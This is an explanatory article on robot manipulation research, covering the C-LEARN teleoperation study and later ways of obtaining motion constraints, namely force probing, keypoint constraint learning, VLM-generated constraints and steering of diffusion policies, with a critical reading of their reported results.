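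None of the four conditions used joint-by-joint control, the slow method that motivated the research. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues reasoned that switches and joysticks would not scale to the 14 joints in the robot's arms, so they used the replica instead. The replica was probably a stronger baseline, but without joint-by-joint control the study can't test Pérez-D'Arpino's estimate for picking up a box or measure how much time C-LEARN would save a bomb-disposal team.

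#### Accuracy and workload

The robot bumped into the target object and other objects, such as the table, less often with suggestions than in any other condition. The main text and the supplement give different p-values for the target result, but both report a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Operators using the suggestions also accidentally moved the target less often than those using either version of the replica arms.

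The planner explains little of the reduction in collisions, since operators without suggestions used the same one. They could also preview their motions. The most likely explanation is that C-LEARN placed the robot's hands better than the operators did by dragging them on a screen, at least in a layout it had a good model of.

The suggestions helped less consistently with grasping. Operators repeated grasps less often with suggestions than with plain screen control, but the researchers report no significant advantage over the replica arms. For full grasps, in which the object touches the palm and all three fingers close around it, the suggestions were significantly better only when compared with the replica arms without the 3D view. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues write that the suggestions improved every objective measure except time. That is true of the estimates, but not every comparison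 was statistically significant.

They interpret the results as avoiding a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In earlier studies, including some on surgical robots, direct control was fastest, while sharing the work with the robot was slower but more accurate. Here the suggestions improved accuracy with no detectable loss of speed. The interpretation is reasonable for these three tasks, but it depends partly on the comparison of times, which was inconclusive.

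Operators also found the work less taxing with the suggestions. They filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Both groups gave the suggestions significantly better scores than any other condition, both in total and for mental demand, physical demand and effort. For time pressure, one comparison fell just short of significance, and the differences in frustration and performance were less consistent.

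#### Differences between the two groups

With plain screen control, the bomb-disposal group took significantly longer than the former Team MIT operators. The study gives the increase as 1.72 without a unit, which probably means 1.72 times as long, since the statistical model uses a logarithmic scale. The two groups' times did not differ significantly in any other condition. In the 2023 version of the study, published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues still describe the suggestions as a "performance equalizer".

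A likely reason for the gap is that Team MIT's operators had used the same interface, Director, in the DARPA contest. The suggestions spared the bomb-disposal group much of the work of positioning virtual hands, which Team MIT's operators had already practiced. Narrowing the time gap would be valuable in an emergency, when people with different training may have to share equipment. But the bomb-disposal group also moved the target by accident more often and repeated more grasps across all conditions, and the researchers found no sign that these differences depended on the condition. With only six people per group, the study also can't establish that the suggestions eliminated the time gap completely.

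Former Team MIT operators were more satisfied with the suggestions than with any other condition, while the bomb-disposal group was significantly more satisfied with them only when compared with plain screen control. Familiarity with the interface could explain the difference, or the former Team MIT operators may have been more generous because Pérez-D'Arpino had been on their team.

At the end, participants gave the four conditions an overall ranking. The former Team MIT operators ranked the replica arms without the 3D view last and had no significant preference among the other three. The bomb-disposal group, whose work had inspired C-LEARN, ranked the suggestions about level with the replica arms with the 3D view, and both ahead of plain screen control.

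## How later methods obtain constraints

C-LEARN infers grasping constraints from what stays nearly constant across demonstrations. For the steps after a grasp, it has only one demonstration, which is much weaker evidence. Researchers have since looked for better evidence in contact forces and in the detours people make. Some skip demonstrations and use an AI model to write the constraints.

### When one motion fits several constraints

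The same recorded hand poses can be consistent with different constraints, or with none. A hand that moves 30 cm in a straight line may be pulling a drawer along its rails, moving through empty air, or sliding a block across a table, where it could just as well have gone sideways. A hand opening a door follows an arc around the hinge, but every arc lies in a plane, so the motion also fits an object sliding on a flat surface.

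Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, have the robot settle the question by pushing. A person guides the arm through the task once, and the software divides the recording into movements. The robot then replays the demonstration, and halfway through each movement in contact with something, it pushes in a direction where the candidate constraints disagree. For a straight movement this direction is

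d = u × n

where u is the direction of travel and n is perpendicular to the surface, so d points sideways along the surface. If the hand can move that way, the object is sliding on a plane. If something blocks it, the object is on a rail. For an arc, the robot pushes away from the supposed axis, which a hinge would prevent and a flat surface would not.

The use of force to tell constraints apart is older. Subramani, Zinn and Gleicher (2018), in *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations*, recorded people handling objects with tongs that contained force sensors. Their method relies on the fact that an ideal constraint does no work:

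δrᵀ f + δπᵀ m = 0

Here δr and δπ are any small shift and rotation that the constraint allows, and f and m are the force and the turning moment it exerts. A drawer's rails, for example, can push sideways but not along the direction of travel. The software fits six types of constraint to the motion, then subtracts friction from the measured forces and checks which types could have produced the rest. In 98 trials with five types, it recognized every hinge, every object sliding flat on a surface and every point moving on a plane, but only 75% of fixed pivots. Without the force data, overall accuracy was 57%.

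This only works if the person pushes against the constraint. In a second experiment, the software sometimes mistook straight and rotating movements for planar ones, which Subramani and colleagues note can happen when the forces are small. Li and Brock add that people who know a task well tend to make as little contact as they can, so a skilled demonstration may contain few useful forces. For this reason, their robot generates its own forces.

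They tested the system on seven tasks with a real arm. In one, the robot inserted a part into a puzzle board and turned it past internal pins. After one demonstration on an orange puzzle, the robot completed that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all ten trials on each. A simpler method that replayed the demonstrated path relative to the board succeeded nine times on the orange puzzle and never on the others. Four methods that learned actions from camera images, with 30 demonstrations each, never completed a puzzle.

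Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah did not compare C-LEARN with a replayed path. The puzzle results suggest that a replay may do almost as well as constraints when the object stays the same, but fail when its shape changes. They don't show how a replay would do on a different robot.

One demonstration was not always enough. A policy (a program that chooses the robot's actions from what it senses) that was learned on one door lock failed in all 20 trials on a second lock. It succeeded in 15 after a person corrected the robot once, and in all 20 after another correction. On four latches the robot succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, but a person had to demonstrate the grasp for each latch. Li and Brock also adjusted force limits for some objects and used patterned stickers to help the camera.

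Li and Brock's robot sometimes succeeded even with the wrong constraint. The software classified the turning of a drawer handle as a straight movement because the handle turned so little, yet the robot opened both test drawers in all 20 trials. The robot yields to contact and keeps updating its estimate of which way the object can move. When they deliberately tilted the estimated axis of a coffee machine's filter holder by 20 degrees and shifted it by 10 cm, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials. C-LEARN plans each movement in advance, so an error in a constraint would cause an error in the motion.

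Probing can find only constraints that physically resist the robot's motion. A tray tilts freely in the air, so pushing it would not reveal that it has to stay level. Li and Brock also chose their four types of movement in advance: straight, rotating, planar and free. Their system can't handle soft objects or tasks where the shape of the path is the goal, such as writing.

### Constraints that explain a detour

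*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), a method that learns constraints from video. It assumes that people generally avoid unnecessary movement. If a person carries a cup around an obstacle instead of taking the shorter, direct route, the detour is evidence that something rules out the direct route.

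An early version came from Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Berenson is the researcher who had commented on C-LEARN for MIT News, and Chou is also an author of the KCL paper. They divided the space into cells z and set O(z) to 1 for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one. The software generates paths that would have reached the same goal at a lower cost, such as a shorter distance. Each of these must break an unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. This gives two conditions:

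Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of a demonstrated path

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of a cheaper path

In one example, a 5 × 5 grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256. Adding the more efficient paths reduced them to three, which no further demonstration could have distinguished.

The method requires knowing what the demonstrator was trying to minimize. If that is distance, the method learns nothing from a straight path, because no shorter path exists. In C-LEARN's example of pulling a cylinder out of a tube, the straight pull is also the shortest, so this kind of reasoning could not show that the task requires a straight pull.

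KCL starts from video with depth information. The software picks out the objects, tracks a few points on each (the keypoints) and learns a model of how they move. It assumes that the demonstrator kept the total squared movement of the keypoints, J, as small as the constraints allowed. One type of candidate constraint keeps a keypoint p at least a distance √ρ from the center c of another object:

g = ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0

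Another limits how far a line between two keypoints may tilt away from an axis, which can keep a cup upright. The software has to find the values of ρ and the tilt limits that would make the demonstration a sensible choice. For this it uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for the solution of a constrained optimization problem:

∇J + Σᵢ λᵢ ∇gᵢ + Σⱼ νⱼ ∇hⱼ = 0, with gᵢ ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0

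The terms with h keep the motion consistent with the learned model. The rest works like a rubber band stretched around a post. The first term is the band's pull toward a shorter path. The post can push only outward (λᵢ ≥ 0), and only where the band touches it (λᵢgᵢ = 0). When the band is at rest, the forces cancel. KCL infers the size of the post from the shape of the band. People don't move perfectly efficiently, so it finds the values that leave the smallest imbalance.

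Qiu and colleagues compared KCL with three other methods on a simulated arm that had to carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. K-VIL infers constraints from the variance between demonstrations, much as C-LEARN does. ReKep, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), uses constraints that a vision-language model generates as code. MBIRL learns only a cost function, with no hard constraints. Each method got the cup to its goal in all 1,000 of its trials.

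| Method | Met the constraint learned from the demonstration | Avoided the actual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| KCL | 100% | 100% |
| K-VIL | 63.5% | 97.1% |
| ReKep | 64.9% | 97.7% |
| MBIRL | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The first column favors KCL because it measures whether the cup kept a distance that KCL had inferred. A path can pass closer to the obstacle and still be safe. K-VIL and ReKep were only two or three percentage points behind KCL in avoiding the actual obstacle.

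MBIRL's failure fits Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah's argument that a robot needs explicit constraints. But MBIRL's model of how the cup moves also had a prediction error about nine times as large as KCL's, which may have contributed to the failure.

Qiu and colleagues cite C-LEARN among methods that need printed markers or focus on equality constraints, such as "these axes are parallel", while KCL learns limits, such as a minimum distance. They did not test C-LEARN, and K-VIL's result is at most a rough guide to how C-LEARN would have done, because K-VIL uses keypoints and generates motion differently.

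KCL removes some of the work that C-LEARN leaves to the operator, because it can find where one stage of a task ends and the next begins without marked keyframes. In a simulated knot-tying task, it recovered the stage boundaries and picked the correct sequence of stages from three candidates, but the imbalance for the correct sequence was less than 1% below that of the runner-up. On a real arm, after learning from videos of a person, it completed all five trials of a pouring task and all five of placing a hammer on a shelf.

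Like C-LEARN, KCL can choose only from families of constraints that a researcher has set in advance. The software finds the distances and angles and determines which candidates matter, but the researcher has to decide that distances and angles are worth considering.

### Constraints written by a vision-language model

ReKep replaces both the demonstration and the catalog of constraint types with a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text. The user gives an instruction, such as "pour tea into a cup", and a camera supplies an image with depth.

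Other vision models first divide the image into objects and propose keypoints on them. The software prints a number next to each keypoint and gives the image and the instruction to the vision-language model, which was GPT-4o in the original system. The model divides the task into stages and writes Python functions for each. A function takes the positions of the keypoints and returns a number, and the constraint holds if that number is zero or less. To put the spout of a teapot 10 cm above a cup, for example, it could write

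f = ‖k_spout − (k_cup + 10 cm upward)‖ − 1 cm

with a tolerance of 1 cm. Some functions apply at the end of a stage, much like the constraints at C-LEARN's keyframes. Others apply throughout, such as one that keeps the teapot upright on its way to the cup.

The planner recomputes the motion about ten times a second as the keypoints move. If someone takes the cup out of the gripper, the robot can return to an earlier stage. The planner also penalizes collisions, which C-LEARN's planner ignored.

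Since the model writes code, it can express any relation that arithmetic on the keypoints can describe. The robot also doesn't need stored grasps for each type of object. But the constraints depend on what the vision-language model learned in training. No demonstration shows that a person did the task this way, and the planner enforces constraints even when they are wrong, as in C-LEARN. Qiu and colleagues cite invented constraints and errors in the prompt as reasons to learn from demonstrations instead.

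*GeoManip* (2025) describes a similar system that divides the instruction into subtasks, identifies the relevant parts of the objects, generates geometric constraints between those parts, and converts the constraints into cost functions for a planner. The researchers still supply some basic geometric principles by hand for generating the constraints. Converting the constraints into costs also gives up some of what C-LEARN was designed for, because costs are not hard constraints.

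According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), ReKep, GeoManip and related methods separate interpreting a task from computing the motion. C-LEARN had made the same separation, using demonstrations instead of a language model.

In recent tests by Qiu and colleagues, ReKep always reached the goal, but it avoided the obstacle in 97.7% of trials with the cup, 60.8% with a simulated car and 24% when two arms had to pull a rope past an obstacle. KCL avoided it in 100%, 100% and 92% of trials, respectively. The tests were run by KCL's developers, on tasks where keeping a distance is the main difficulty. They did not measure ReKep's advantage, which is that it can attempt a new task from a sentence.

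### The authors' later work

In her 2019 thesis, Pérez-D'Arpino avoided C-LEARN's fixed order of steps by having a block-building robot choose its steps with Monte Carlo tree search. This method tries many sequences of actions in simulation and spends more attempts on those whose beginnings have worked well so far. The search alternated between choosing steps and planning their motions, and the simulation tested whether a given way of building the structure would be stable.

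By 2025 Pérez-D'Arpino was at NVIDIA, and she and Shah had co-written an ICRA paper on a very different kind of robot learning. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) uses policies trained on large numbers of demonstrations. Such a policy has no list of constraints. It avoids walls because the robot avoided them in the demonstrations, and it is reliable only in situations that resemble those demonstrations.

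This makes human help risky. If a person pushes the arm somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover, the policy may have no good way to continue. A sketched path can also run through a wall. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for ways to follow a person's wishes while keeping to behavior the policy had learned.

They mainly used diffusion policies, which start with a random path and remove the noise step by step. One way to steer such a policy is to nudge the path toward the person's input at each step. This roughly amounts to sampling from the sum of two distributions, one for valid paths and one for paths the person would like, so it can produce a path that is good by only one standard. Their preferred method, stochastic sampling, repeats each step several times and approximates the product instead:

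p(τ) · exp(−ξ(τ, z))

Here p(τ) is the probability of path τ under the policy, and ξ measures how far the path is from the person's input z. The product is large only if both factors are large. In a simulated maze, 1% of the unsteered paths hit a wall. Simple nudging raised the rate to 6%, while stochastic sampling kept it at 1% and followed the sketches more closely.

In a toy kitchen with a real robot, people tried to switch the policy from one action to another while it was running, for example by clicking on a different object.

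| Kind of steering | Robot chose the intended action | Robot carried out its action successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, simple nudging | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm got the robot to attempt the right action more often than any other method, but the robot failed so often that not intervening would have worked slightly better. Stochastic sampling worked best overall, although it made the robot less reliable than when nobody steered it. Wang and colleagues still call for a user study.

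With C-LEARN, an operator can catch such errors in advance using the preview and the planner's list of violated constraints. A diffusion policy doesn't provide such a list, so the operator may not find out about a violation until it happens.

Steering of this kind affects only the current attempt. *RoboPrompt* (2026) describes a way to make the improvement last by training the policy on its successful steered attempts. Even a successful attempt may contain hesitation or repeated grasps, so the method keeps only the attempts that resemble expert demonstrations in behavior and duration, and mixes them in equal parts with the original training data.
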